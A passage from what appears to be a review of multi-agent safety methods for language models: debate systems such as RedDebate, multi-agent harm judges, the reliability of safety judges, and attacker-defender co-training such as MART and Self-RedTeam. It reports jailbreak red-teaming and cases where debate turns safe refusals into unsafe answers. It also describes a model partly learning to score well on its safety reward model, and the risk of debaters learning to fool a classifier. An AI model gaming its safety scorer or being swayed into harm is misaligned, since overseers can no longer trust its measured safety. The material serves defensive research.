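Socratic debate had the lowest error rate in all four columns and the highest agreement rates on HarmBench (17.0 and 17.5 per cent, compared with 12.3 and 13.5 for peers). However, the debaters are instructed to give comprehensive, persuasive answers, with no mention of safety, while the Socratic agent is instructed to look for risks, with the suggestion that it ask whether bad actors could misuse an answer. Its questions therefore also remind the debaters about safety. Wu and colleagues found that one sentence of this kind could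 nearly double the share of secure code from a model working alone. Asad and colleagues didn't test a lone model that received the same questions, so it is uncertain how much the debate contributed.

GPT-4o-mini is also a more capable and safer model than most of the debaters. To check whether the debaters improved only because the questioner was stronger, Asad and colleagues gave the Socratic role to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. From the first round to the third, the error rate fell from 34.2 to 9.4 per cent for Gemma, from 41.6 to 14.9 for Qwen and from 66.8 to 57.9 for R1-8B. Answers can evidently improve without a strong questioner. However, the test has no matching run without a questioner, so it doesn't show how much the weak one added. The small model also tended to lose track of the debate in later rounds and ask generic or irrelevant questions.

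More rounds of peer debate lowered the overall error rate a little, from 36.8 per cent with one round to 28.9 with three and 26.4 with five. Adding Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B and GPT-4o-mini to the Mistral trio brought it down to 24.5 per cent, but these two were safer models and would have lowered the average anyway.

Instruction training matters too. When Asad and colleagues replaced Llama with its base version, which hasn't learned to follow instructions, the base model mostly ignored what the other agents had written. Its error rate rose from 33.8 to 43.3 per cent in the second round and ended at 38.8. GPT-OSS-20B, a model with strong safety training, gave unsafe answers only about 1 per cent of the time, but on HarmBench it kept giving short refusals and didn't criticise the other two agents' answers. Those agents still improved.

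### Larger models and repeated sampling

The error rate counts first drafts, so it understates how much answers change by the end. A peer debate among three of the largest models of 2025 shows this more clearly.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (685 billion parameters) | 28.3% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 9.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.8% |

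These large relative falls suggest that revision still works on models that are already fairly safe. However, the test did not include a self-revision run for comparison. Self-revision accounted for much of the gain from peer debate in the main experiments, and it might here too. All three models are also well behind the best ones now available.

A debate produces more text than a single answer, so the extra attempts might explain its advantage. Asad and colleagues tested this by sampling several independent answers from each model in the Gemma trio. The average error rate was 42.8 per cent with three samples and 42.7 per cent with five, so more attempts did not make the typical answer safer.

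Extra samples help if something picks out the safe ones. The error rate was 29.7 per cent when a request counted as safely answered if at least one of five samples was safe, close to the 28.9 per cent for Socratic debate. A developer could come near that figure by using a classifier to discard unsafe samples, though the figure is optimistic because it assumes that the classifier is always right. The Socratic figure includes first drafts, so the two aren't directly comparable.

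### Storing lessons from unsafe answers

Asad and colleagues then switched on the lessons. They tried four kinds of long-term memory.

- **Textual memory** keeps the lessons as text. When a new request arrives, a search finds the five most relevant lessons and adds them to the debaters' prompts.
- **Continuous memory** fine-tunes the debaters on the lessons. It adjusts a small set of added parameters, about 0.1 per cent of the total, and repeats the training on all the lessons so far whenever ten new ones have accumulated.
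- **Unified memory** combines the textual and continuous kinds.
- **Guardrail memory** turns each lesson into a rule that describes a type of harmful request, with examples. A separate program compares each incoming prompt with the rules and rejects it if it matches, before any debater answers.

The next table shows Socratic debate with each kind added. It also includes rule-guided self-critique, which follows Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. In this method, a single model answers, criticises its answer against a rule people wrote in advance, and then revises the answer.

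| Method | HarmBench, Mistral trio | HarmBench, Gemma trio | CoSafe, Mistral trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-guided self-critique | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Socratic debate, no memory | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% |
| Socratic, textual memory | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Socratic, continuous memory | 14.1% | 12.6% | 4.3% |
| Socratic, unified memory | 6.1% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Socratic, guardrail memory | 3.6% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

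Lessons reduced the error rate in every column. In the Gemma trio, each kind of memory reduced it by more than debate had, but in the Mistral trio none did on either benchmark. A separate test with three peers compared lessons with discussion more directly. With one round and no lessons, the error rate on HarmBench was 36.8 per cent. Two further rounds of discussion reduced it to 28.9 per cent. Adding textual lessons to the single round instead, in which the agents never read one another's answers, reduced it to 16.5 per cent. Lessons and three rounds together reduced it to 11.7 per cent, but with lessons it rose to 18.0 per cent after four rounds and 18.4 per cent after five.

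Adding lessons can also remove the questioner's advantage. With textual memory, the Mistral trio had an error rate of 11.5 per cent when debating as plain peers and 15.2 per cent in Socratic debate. Socratic debate had the lower error rate with continuous memory and with unified memory.

Asad and colleagues gave Qwen the textual lessons from HarmBench and had it answer prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, in a single round. The error rate fell from 41.5 to 6.5 per cent, which is good evidence that the lessons carry over to other kinds of prompts. Once someone has written the lessons, a user could get this result without holding a debate.

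### Rules that block the prompt

Guardrail memory has the lowest HarmBench error rates, but unlike the other methods in the study, it blocks some prompts before they reach the debaters. In the Gemma trio, the rules blocked between 61 and 74 per cent of HarmBench prompts, so most were never debated. The low error rates mainly show that a filter can recognise the kinds of request in HarmBench.

The filter also had an advantage on this benchmark, because the guardrail figures come partly from material that the system had already seen. Asad and colleagues built the rules for the Mistral trio from 120 randomly chosen HarmBench debates, which gave 68 lessons that were merged into 44 rules. They chose 120 because it gave better results than 80 or 200. In the published example, the rule lists the original HarmBench prompt among its examples of what to reject. The paper doesn't describe setting those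 prompts aside when measuring the error rate.

The filter caused software failures on 25.0 per cent of Phi's HarmBench answers and 21.5 per cent of Gemma's, and the scores exclude these answers. Phi's 2.0 per cent error rate with guardrails therefore covers only the remaining three quarters of its answers.

### Debate compared with written rules

On HarmBench, giving a model written rules for critiquing its own answers helped more than adding a second agent to debate them. Self-critique with written rules did better than any debate without memory, beating Socratic debate by 5.6 points in the Mistral trio and by 20.6 points in the Gemma trio.

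On CoSafe, by contrast, self-critique had a higher error rate than a single answer from the same models. The rate was 8.1 per cent with the Mistral trio and 11.2 per cent with the Gemma trio, and with Llama it rose from 7.5 per cent to 12.8 per cent. The rules may suit blunt requests better than ones whose harmful meaning depends on the conversation, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

Asad and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that Socratic debate with memory consistently outperforms self-critique. With textual memory, the difference on HarmBench was only 0.2 points for the Mistral trio, and with continuous memory, self-critique did better in the Gemma trio by 8.3 to 12.6 per cent. Debate has a clear advantage with unified memory and on the jailbreaks, where peers with textual memory had error rates of 12.0 per cent for Gemma, 5.3 per cent for Qwen and 27.0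 per cent for R1-8B, compared with 44.0, 22.5 and 50.0 per cent for self-critique.

This still compares a debate that has learned lessons with a lone self-critic that has fixed rules. The missing experiment would give the self-critic the same lessons. Given how much the lessons helped in a single round, I would expect that to close most of the gap.

### What the extra computation buys

A debater generates about 2,100 tokens (word fragments) per turn on average, compared with 1,350 for a self-critic. Asad and colleagues therefore let self-critique continue until it had used about as many tokens as a three-round debate, but it still ended with more unsafe answers. Qwen needed up to nine revisions to come near the debate's result, and R1-8B made no further corrections after the third. The debaters in this comparison almost certainly had stored lessons, because self-critique was already far ahead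 of debate without stored lessons on HarmBench. The result shows that repeating the same rules has diminishing returns, but it doesn't isolate the value of discussion.

Debate was faster than self-critique in this study, despite the longer text. Each turn of self-critique takes three model calls in sequence, to answer, criticise and revise, while a debater reads and revises in one call. With Qwen, a turn took 21.6 seconds in debate and 28.2 seconds in self-critique. The Socratic agent added about 6 per cent to the time and 11 per cent to the tokens.

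If the aim is only to get a safe answer, a debate can stop as soon as all three agents give safe answers in the same round. On HarmBench, this removed 1,686 of the 3,600 answers. But some agents would have given unsafe answers in later rounds, and stopping early loses the lessons from those failures. Without those lessons, the error rate of the system with textual memory rose from 16.0 to 17.8 per cent.

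### Safe answers that become unsafe

Those later failures are common enough that Asad and colleagues treat them as a benefit, since a debate that provokes unsafe answers also helps find weaknesses. Llama and Phi were especially prone to them. Both often began with a brief, cautious reply, then gave unsafe answers as the discussion went on. Devil-angel debate caused the most of these changes, while Socratic debate caused fewer but took fewer rounds.

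In one transcript, three agents receive a request to plan an intrusion into a computer system. One refuses in a short reply and the other two comply. In the second round, the agent that refused thanks the others for a solid foundation and proposes a different method. The instructions probably contribute to this change, because they tell debaters to build on one another's ideas and avoid overly brief responses, and refusals tend to be very short.

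This discovery is useful to a developer testing models in private, but in a user-facing system it is a new kind of failure that the agreement rate doesn't measure. *Amplified Vulnerabilities* reports a worse outcome, in which four debate systems gave more harmful output than single agents even on unaltered prompts. Debate lowered the average error rate in RedDebate, but that average includes unsafe answers that would have been safe without debate.

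### The classifier and the other checks

RedDebate uses LlamaGuard both to decide which debates produce lessons and to score the final results. If LlamaGuard misses a type of harm, the system writes no lesson about it and the error rate doesn't count it. The debaters could also learn to write answers that LlamaGuard labels safe but that are no safer than before. This doesn't affect the comparisons without memory, where the labels never reach the agents, but it makes the much lower error rates with memory less certain.

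To check the classifier, Asad and colleagues compared its labels with human judgements on 315 answers from HarmBench debates. Its labels matched the human judgements on 87 per cent of the answers, with precision of 90 per cent and recall of 94 per cent. Labels from GPT-4o-mini, the alternative, matched on 81 per cent.

These figures are consistent with each other only if about four fifths of the sample belonged to the class that the precision and recall describe. That class was presumably the safe answers, since most answers in these debates were safe. If so, LlamaGuard classified as safe roughly 40 per cent of the answers that humans called unsafe, though rounding makes this estimate very imprecise. The true error rates would then be higher than the published ones. The ranking of methods would hold only if LlamaGuard missed unsafe answers about equally often for each method, but debaters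 tend to surround an answer with warnings, which might make their unsafe answers harder to detect.

To check for over-refusal, Asad and colleagues tested the Mistral trio on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The table shows the share of prompts each model answered without refusing.

| Memory | Mistral | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| Textual | 72.8% | 83.2% | 80.8% |
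| Continuous | 74.0% | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Unified | 59.6% | 85.6% | 72.8% |
| Guardrail | 80.6% | 91.2% | 80.5% |

Textual and continuous memory caused no general increase in refusals. Unified memory, which had looked like the best method that doesn't block prompts, made Mistral refuse many more harmless requests. Guardrails apparently made two of the models refuse less often, even though a filter can only add refusals. The software around the filter may have changed the models' prompts. On 1,000 ordinary trivia questions, refusals stayed below 2 per cent with every kind of memory.

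Asad and colleagues report no such figures for the Gemma trio, whose guardrails blocked the most prompts and had the lowest error rate. They also did not test whether an attacker could plant misleading lessons in the memory, a risk they acknowledge.

### When most of the agents are wrong

In RedDebate, the mix of safe and unsafe answers arises by itself, but Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled it in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*. They wrote 100 cases, each with a question and a set of web passages, some giving safe advice and others hazardous advice. Each agent studied its own share of the passages, questioned the other agents and then made a final recommendation. An arbiter read the passages and the whole debate, then decided what advice to adopt.

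The conditions used the same passages but differed in how many agents argued for the hazardous advice and how much authority or confidence those agents had. The table shows how often the arbiter adopted the unsafe advice when every agent ran on the model deepseek-chat.

| Condition | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral debate | 0% | 0% |
| A minority argues for the unsafe advice | 1% | 0% |
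| A majority argues for it | 68% | 100% |
| An agent with a senior title argues for it | 14% | 86% |
| Its supporters sound certain | 33% | 100% |

A single model that read the same passages never adopted the unsafe advice. The arbiter therefore had enough information to decide correctly, but the debate led it to the wrong answer. GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also adopted the unsafe advice every time a majority argued for it.

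Because the instructions forced some agents to take the unsafe side, these figures don't measure how often a bad majority would form in practice. RedDebate suggests that one could form fairly often with weak models. Without debate, Mistral gave unsafe answers to more than half of HarmBench requests, so a team of three such models would regularly start with two or three unsafe answers.

Mao and colleagues reduced the worst rate to 2 per cent by changing what the arbiter does. The arbiter first decides from the passages alone, then reads the debate with names, titles and expressions of certainty removed. It may change its decision only if the debate contains safe evidence it had not considered. Without the initial decision, the unsafe majority still won 16 per cent of the time. The method works largely by holding the arbiter to the answer it would have given without a debate, which was already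 safe in these cases.

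## Experiments in which several agents judge whether an answer is harmful

In RedDebate, discussion sometimes turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. Agents that only judge another model's answer can't do this, because they label or block the answer without changing it. They can still let a harmful answer through or block a harmless one, and when they block an answer, the user gets a refusal rather than a safe alternative. Judging is also easier to test than revising, because different judges can read the same stored answers and researchers can compare their verdicts with labels from people.

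### A panel that divides the work

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, built an early filter of this kind, in which small open models check a larger model's answers. The filter reads the answer but not the user's message, because a jailbreak in the message might fool the filter too. One version uses three agents.

1. **Input.** An input agent puts the answer into a template that states the filter's goal and OpenAI's content policy.
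2. **Intention.** The first member of the panel works out the purpose behind the answer.
3. **Likely prompt.** The second infers what plain request could have produced it. Without the jailbreak's misleading instructions, a harmful request should be easier to recognise.
4. **Verdict.** The third reads both analyses and labels the answer valid or invalid.
5. **Output.** An output agent passes a valid answer to the user and replaces an invalid one with a fixed refusal.

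The panel members in AutoDefense divide the work and do not argue. A coordinator calls on them in a fixed order, and none has instructions to oppose another. The experiments therefore test whether splitting up a judgement helps, not whether debate helps. In the two-agent version, one agent does both analyses and the other gives the verdict. In the one-agent version, the agent does everything in one reply.

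Zeng and colleagues used a jailbreak to put 390 harmful questions to GPT-3.5, five times each. With no filter, 55.7 per cent of these attempts succeeded. They also ran the filter on answers to 1,000 ordinary requests to measure how often it wrongly blocked an answer. The table shows five of the nine models they tried as the filter.

| Model in the filter | Attacks that still succeed (one, two, three agents) | Harmless answers blocked (one, two, three agents) |
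|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 9.4%, 8.8%, 8.0% | 9.2%, 6.6%, 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.9%, 3.5%, 3.1% | 17.2%, 40.3%, 37.3% |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.7%, 10.9%, 6.1% | 3.0%, 5.3%, 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4%, 12.9%, 14.0% | 4.4%, 1.0%, 1.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.3%, 18.2%, 22.3% | 37.8%, 5.2%, 2.4% |

With Llama-2-13B, the model that Zeng and colleagues recommend, one agent stopped 83 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, two stopped 84 per cent and three 86 per cent. Most of the protection came from asking one agent to reason through the steps. An earlier filter called Self Defense, which also had a model check the answer but without these steps, let 43.6 per cent of attacks succeed.

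Going from one agent to three reduced both the attacks let through and the harmless answers blocked for only two of the nine models. For the other seven, it made the filter either stricter or more lenient, which sometimes still improved overall accuracy. Vicuna-7B let more attacks through but stopped blocking over a third of harmless answers, and its overall accuracy rose from 69 to 92 per cent. Llama-2-7B became stricter, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 72 per cent.

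On one graphics processor, a check with Llama-2-13B took 2.8 seconds with one agent, 5.5 with two and 7.0 with three. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the single agent's tendency to skip reasoning steps. Because the agents in a panel are copies of one model with different instructions, much of the benefit may come simply from making that model complete every step.

Adding a different model had a clearer effect. When LlamaGuard joined the Llama-2-7B panel as a fourth agent, the share of harmless answers blocked fell from 37.3 to 6.8 per cent, while attack success rose from 3.1 to 11.1 per cent. The four-agent panel let through about as many attacks as a single Llama-2-7B agent and blocked fewer than half as many harmless answers.

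### A critic and a defender before a judge

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, tested whether small models that debate could replace a single expensive model as the judge. For the test they built HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 answers with human labels. The answers come from 11 target models, which received 100 harmful requests either plainly or through one of 11 kinds of attack.

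The system first screens out obvious refusals, removes meaningless text from the answer and picks the five safety aspects most relevant to the case. A critic then points out violations under these aspects and proposes a risk level. A defender offers other interpretations or counter-evidence and proposes its own level. The two continue for up to three rounds but stop early if they agree on the risk or start repeating themselves. A judge reads the exchange and gives a score from 1 to 10. Each side has one agent, so neither position has a majority, unlike in the debates where Mao and colleagues' arbiter followed the larger group.

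Lin and colleagues measure agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The correction matters because most answers are safe. Suppose people label 30 per cent of answers harmful, close to the average attack success rate in HAJailBench. A judge that labels every answer safe would agree with them 70 per cent of the time, but its κ would be zero. If a judge also labels 30 per cent harmful, a κ of 0.733 means it agrees with people on about 89 per cent of answers, and a κ of 0.759 means about 90 per cent.

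| Judge | κ with human labels | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one direct judgement | 0.759 | $0.90 |
| Critic, defender and judge, Qwen3-14B | 0.733 | $0.41 |
| Critic, defender and judge, Qwen3-4B | 0.644 | $0.27 |
| JailJudge, Qwen3-14B | 0.555 | $0.43 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, a safety classifier | 0.351 | not given |
| LlamaGuard3-8B, a safety classifier | −0.006 | $0.01 |

The debate nearly matched GPT-4o for 46 per cent of the price. The prices are from mid-2025 and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the saving may not hold against current judges. The labelling procedure slightly favoured GPT-4o. A second pair of annotators reviewed an answer only if the first human score, GPT-4o's score and a DeepSeek model's score were more than two points apart. They therefore rechecked human mistakes that were far from the models' scores, but left mistakes that matched both models in the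 labels.

JailJudge, an earlier system in which several agents judge and vote, is a useful comparison because it used the same model and cost about as much as the debate. The debate did better, so extra model calls are evidently not enough by themselves. The gap was smaller on JailJudge's own test data, with a κ of 0.684 for the debate and 0.601 for JailJudge.

Lin and colleagues also varied the number of rounds.

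| Rounds of debate | κ | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $0.12 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $0.29 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $0.36 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $0.41 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $0.44 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $0.47 |

The first exchange accounts for about three quarters of the gain. The differences between three, four and five rounds are small, and the paper gives no margins of error, so they are weak evidence that long debates make the results worse. Choosing safety aspects mattered little once there was a debate, since the three-round system still had a κ of 0.724 without that step. A judge with no debate, no chosen aspects, no screening and no cleaning had a κ of 0.520.

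The effect of each role is unknown because Lin and colleagues never removed the critic or the defender separately. A critic alone might catch as many harmful answers, and the defender might mainly prevent false alarms or add nothing. They also didn't test a single Qwen3-14B judge with the same $0.41 budget for longer reasoning or repeated verdicts. *RADAR* (2025), which describes another safety judge built from several roles, also lists the best division of roles as an open question.

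### Argument or written policy

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison between debate and single judges that reason before they answer. The system gives an attacker, a defender and a judge the passages from written safety policies that best match the answer under review, as selected by a search program. The attacker argues that the answer breaks the policy or could lead to real harm. The defender points to exemptions, practical obstacles or legitimate sources of the same information. After two rounds, the judge scores the policy breach and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each. A total of 5 or 6 is unsafe, 4 is borderline, and anything lower is safe.

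The next table compares accuracy on eight test sets with accuracy on a separate collection of answers to nine kinds of attack. Three people labelled the answers in that collection.

| Judge | Average of eight test sets | Separate human-labelled collection |
|---|---|---|
| Single reasoning judge, Llama-3-70B | 86% | 76.9% |
| CourtGuard, Llama-3-70B | 86% | 91.6% |
| Single reasoning judge, GPT-OSS-20B | 85% | 78.8% |
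| CourtGuard, GPT-OSS-20B | 87% | 91.4% |
| JailJudge, GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 91.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 82% | 91.9% |

Debate made almost no difference on the eight test sets but a large one on the separate collection. The most likely reason is that the annotators of that collection followed a safety policy from the industry group MLCommons, which CourtGuard's agents could read and the single reasoning judges could not. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a single model designed to apply whatever policy it receives, did as well as the debate, so an argument between an attacker and a defender is not necessary to reach that accuracy. Reading the policy is not necessary either, since JailJudge did as well without it.

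Suleymanov and colleagues partly separated the effects of debate and retrieved policy passages in an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system. GPT-OSS-20B judged 78.1 per cent of HarmBench answers correctly without debate or retrieved passages, 80.0 per cent when debate drew on the MLCommons policy, and 85.2 per cent when it drew on OpenAI's policy as well. With Llama-3-70B, debate using only the MLCommons policy did slightly worse than the judge without debate on two of three large test sets. Adding OpenAI's policy helped both models on all three. The ablation doesn't include a single judge that reads both policies, so it doesn't show how much the debate itself adds.

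Written policies have the practical advantage that a developer can replace them without retraining the judge. Given Wikipedia's rules on vandalism instead of safety rules, CourtGuard classified 90 of 100 edits correctly. GPT-OSS-Safeguard also classified 90 correctly, and CourtGuard's underlying model alone classified 86.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result for several agents in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research that includes its own tests. Their multi-agent judge, which assesses an answer over several steps, had an F1 score of 0.99 against human labels, compared with 0.90 for LlamaGuard. But LlamaGuard was 47 times faster and used one eighteenth of the tokens. Xu and colleagues leave open whether agents need to check one another repeatedly, so their result supports using several perspectives more than it supports debate.

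These comparisons leave out the strongest current models. Lin and colleagues' best single judge was GPT-4o, and Suleymanov and colleagues used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. A more capable judge's reasoning may already cover both sides of a case, so a debate might add less.

### What agreement with people measures

Human labels depend on the annotators' instructions. Lin and colleagues' annotators decided whether an answer would materially help someone do harm, while those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, decided whether the model had tried to comply. Malicious code that doesn't run could count as fairly safe under the first rule and harmful under the second. The same judge can therefore agree well with one set of labels and poorly with the other.

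Annotators can also apply a rule differently from the people who wrote it. One answer in JailJudge's data recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes but is labeled "safe". CourtGuard classified it as unsafe because the MLCommons policy forbids presenting harmful misinformation as fact. Suleymanov and colleagues reasonably consider the label wrong, but the disagreement still lowers CourtGuard's measured accuracy.

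*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges whose standards differed in a similar way. Their judgments were fairly close on requests about violence and other obvious harms. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges disagreed. If judges with different standards debate, the verdict may depend on which standard prevails, so they need a shared policy before they start.

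A judge can give consistent verdicts a high percentage of the time while barely distinguishing between answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the advice into five other languages and checked whether each judge gave the same safety verdict in each language. The Command-A model was consistent in 98.7 per cent of comparisons, but its score after correcting for chance agreement was only 0.09 out of 1, because it gave nearly every answer the same label.

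Some 2026 studies find good agreement between model judges and people. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a model and human annotators followed the same scoring guidelines, and κ between them was 0.81 to 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe labels in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, though lower for finer grades. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that two model judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, on a balanced sample of 80 items.

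*A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges to be much less reliable. Its data come from five attacks on four open models, using requests from HarmBench. People labelled 6,642 answers that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22 per cent. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges, including LlamaGuard, were right only slightly more than half the time.

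Most answers to attacks are plain refusals or irrelevant text, and the first judge had already removed those. The remaining answers looked harmful to at least one judge, so the low accuracy describes hard cases and doesn't show that safety judges usually guess. A deployed filter would also process many easier cases. But the hard cases matter most when researchers compare strong attacks or defences, and they are also where debate would have to help enough to justify the extra computation.

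LlamaGuard's results vary widely between studies. On CourtGuard's human-labelled collection, version 3 was right 64 per cent of the time and version 4 was right 82 per cent of the time. On RedDebate's answers, LlamaGuard's labels matched people's 87 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues report a κ of 0.80 for it, while Lin and colleagues' figure is about zero. The studies differ in the versions, answers and labelling rules they used. Lin and colleagues also had to convert LlamaGuard's two labels into their ten-point scale, and the size of the gap between their score and the others suggests that the set-up may have contributed.

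### When the scorer and the defence miss the same answers

Judges also score defences, and the scores can be misleading if the judge and the defence make similar mistakes. Zeng and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases to find clear refusals, then asked GPT-4 whether each remaining answer was harmful. A harmful answer that both the AutoDefense panel and GPT-4 missed was therefore counted as a failed attack.

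In a hypothetical test, a filter lets through 20 of 100 harmful answers, and the scorer also misses 20 of the 100. If the scorer's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, it will find about 16 of the 20 answers that got through, and the filter will seem to have stopped 84 per cent. If the scorer misses exactly the same 20 as the filter, the filter will seem to have stopped all 100. LlamaGuard's double role in RedDebate carries the same risk.

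*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers evidence that different judges share mistakes. Three of the judges were right on more than half of the balanced sample, but on at most 30 per cent of the answers that all the other judges had got wrong. For some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on verdicts that people disagreed with. Averaging the judges' scores didn't solve the problem. The judges worked separately, so discussion might still expose some of the errors.

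A scorer's false alarms distort results in the other direction. Some attacks generate thousands of answers and count as successful if the scorer flags any of them, so with enough attempts the scorer will probably flag a harmless answer by mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the measured success rate by the scorer's precision. In one comparison, an attack that tries many slightly altered prompts had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. A defence against that attack could look poor because of the scorer's mistakes.

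Using several scorers at least shows how uncertain a result is. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent safety classifiers gave attack success rates that differed by about 30 per cent for the same two target models. The judges in *ShallowDefend* (2026) agreed only moderately on individual answers, so the paper reports its defence's results under more than one judge. But if all the scorers miss the same harmful answers, only people can find them, by reading a sample of the answers that both the defence and the scorers passed. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead read only answers that a judge had already flagged.

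## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

Developers can have an attacker and a defender compete before release and train on their exchanges, rather than running a debate or a filter on every request. The training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and users interact only with the trained defender. Each reply needs only one model call, and there is no transcript in which an unsafe draft could appear. But scoring mistakes also affect the weights, where they are harder to spot than a bad verdict in a debate.

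### Training in rounds

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built *MART*, an early system that trains an attacker and a target model against each other. They started with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had little safety training and about 2,400 hostile prompts written by people. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts similar to ones that had worked before, and the target model answered them. One reward model scored the answers for safety and another scored them for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training examples for the attacker, and answers that scored well on both measures became training examples for the target.

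After four rounds, the share of answers that the safety reward model counted as violations had fallen from 31.4 to 4.8 per cent, a relative fall of 84.7 per cent. The share that human raters counted as violations fell less, from 17.2 to 8.0 per cent. The reward model flagged more answers than the raters did before training and fewer afterwards, as one would expect if the target had partly learned to score well on the reward model.

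New attack prompts also became less effective, drawing violations 31.9 per cent of the time in the second round and 10.2 per cent in the fourth. Ge and colleagues stopped there because too few attacks succeeded to supply another round of training.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, whose equilibrium theorem was discussed earlier, updates the attacker and the defender continuously. Liu and colleagues use one model for both roles and give it different instructions for each.

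1. **Seed.** Training starts from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless, from the WildJailbreak collection. Half of each kind go straight to the defender and the rest go to the attacker.
2. **Attack.** The attacker rewrites its request. It tries to get a harmful request past the defender, or to make a harmless one look suspicious, while keeping the original intent.
3. **Reply.** The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
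4. **Score.** WildGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters, labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. **Update.** Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded outputs more likely in each role. Both sets of changes go into the same weights.

Both roles reason before they write, and neither the opponent nor the classifier sees this reasoning. The main reward has one part for harm and one for refusal. If each is worth one point, the scores are as follows.

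| Request | Reply | Harm part | Refusal part | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer, no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a bonus if WildGuard puts the rewritten request in the same class as the original. Both roles earn a bonus for separating their reasoning from their answer.

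Training on these rewards alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation, so the full method adds 30,000 harmless examples with answers from the original model. A run takes roughly two to four hours on four GPUs.

Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, but the attacker can pick up the defender's habits, such as refusing requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 25.3 per cent of its attack tasks, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1 per cent or less.

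### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

Many of these systems use a training method called GRPO. It samples several replies to one prompt and gives each reply an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the defender always refuses an attack or always complies with it, all its replies earn nearly the same reward, and it learns almost nothing from that prompt. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model already refused the plain harmful requests and complied with the rewritten ones, so most prompts gave little signal. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a defender trained on a fixed set of prompts soon produced almost no harmful replies in training, but it did worse on many outside tests than one that faced a changing attacker.

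Training an attacker against a fixed defender also has a drawback, because the attacker can find one approach that works and repeat it in different words. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how varied the attacks were as well as how successful. An attacker trained together with its defender produced attacks that were 17.8 per cent more varied than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender, as measured by similarity in meaning.

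They also had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and the effective number of tactics is 2^H.

When the attacker was trained against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic, and the effective number of tactics was 1.9. With co-training, the most common tactic made up 29.8 per cent of attacks, and the effective number was 4.6. Five tactics still accounted for about 99 per cent of the co-trained attacks, so the defender got hardly any practice against the other thirty. The co-trained attacks were only about 4 per cent more varied than the untrained model's, so co-training seems mainly to preserve variety that the attacker would otherwise lose.

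### What the published percentages mean

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of that Llama model without its safety training. The table shows results for the standard Llama model. "Disguised" requests are written to look like jailbreaks, whether or not they are harmful.

| Measure | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
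|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, plain requests (WildGuardTest) | 6.3% | 0.3% | −6.0 | −95% |
| Attack success, disguised requests (WildGuardTest) | 23.7% | 9.4% | −14.3 | −60% |
| Attack success, disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 67.5% | 21.4% | −46.1 | −68% |
| Attack success, disguised requests (HarmBench) | 25.9% | 14.4% | −11.5 | −44% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 98.4% | 93.6% | −4.8 | −5% |
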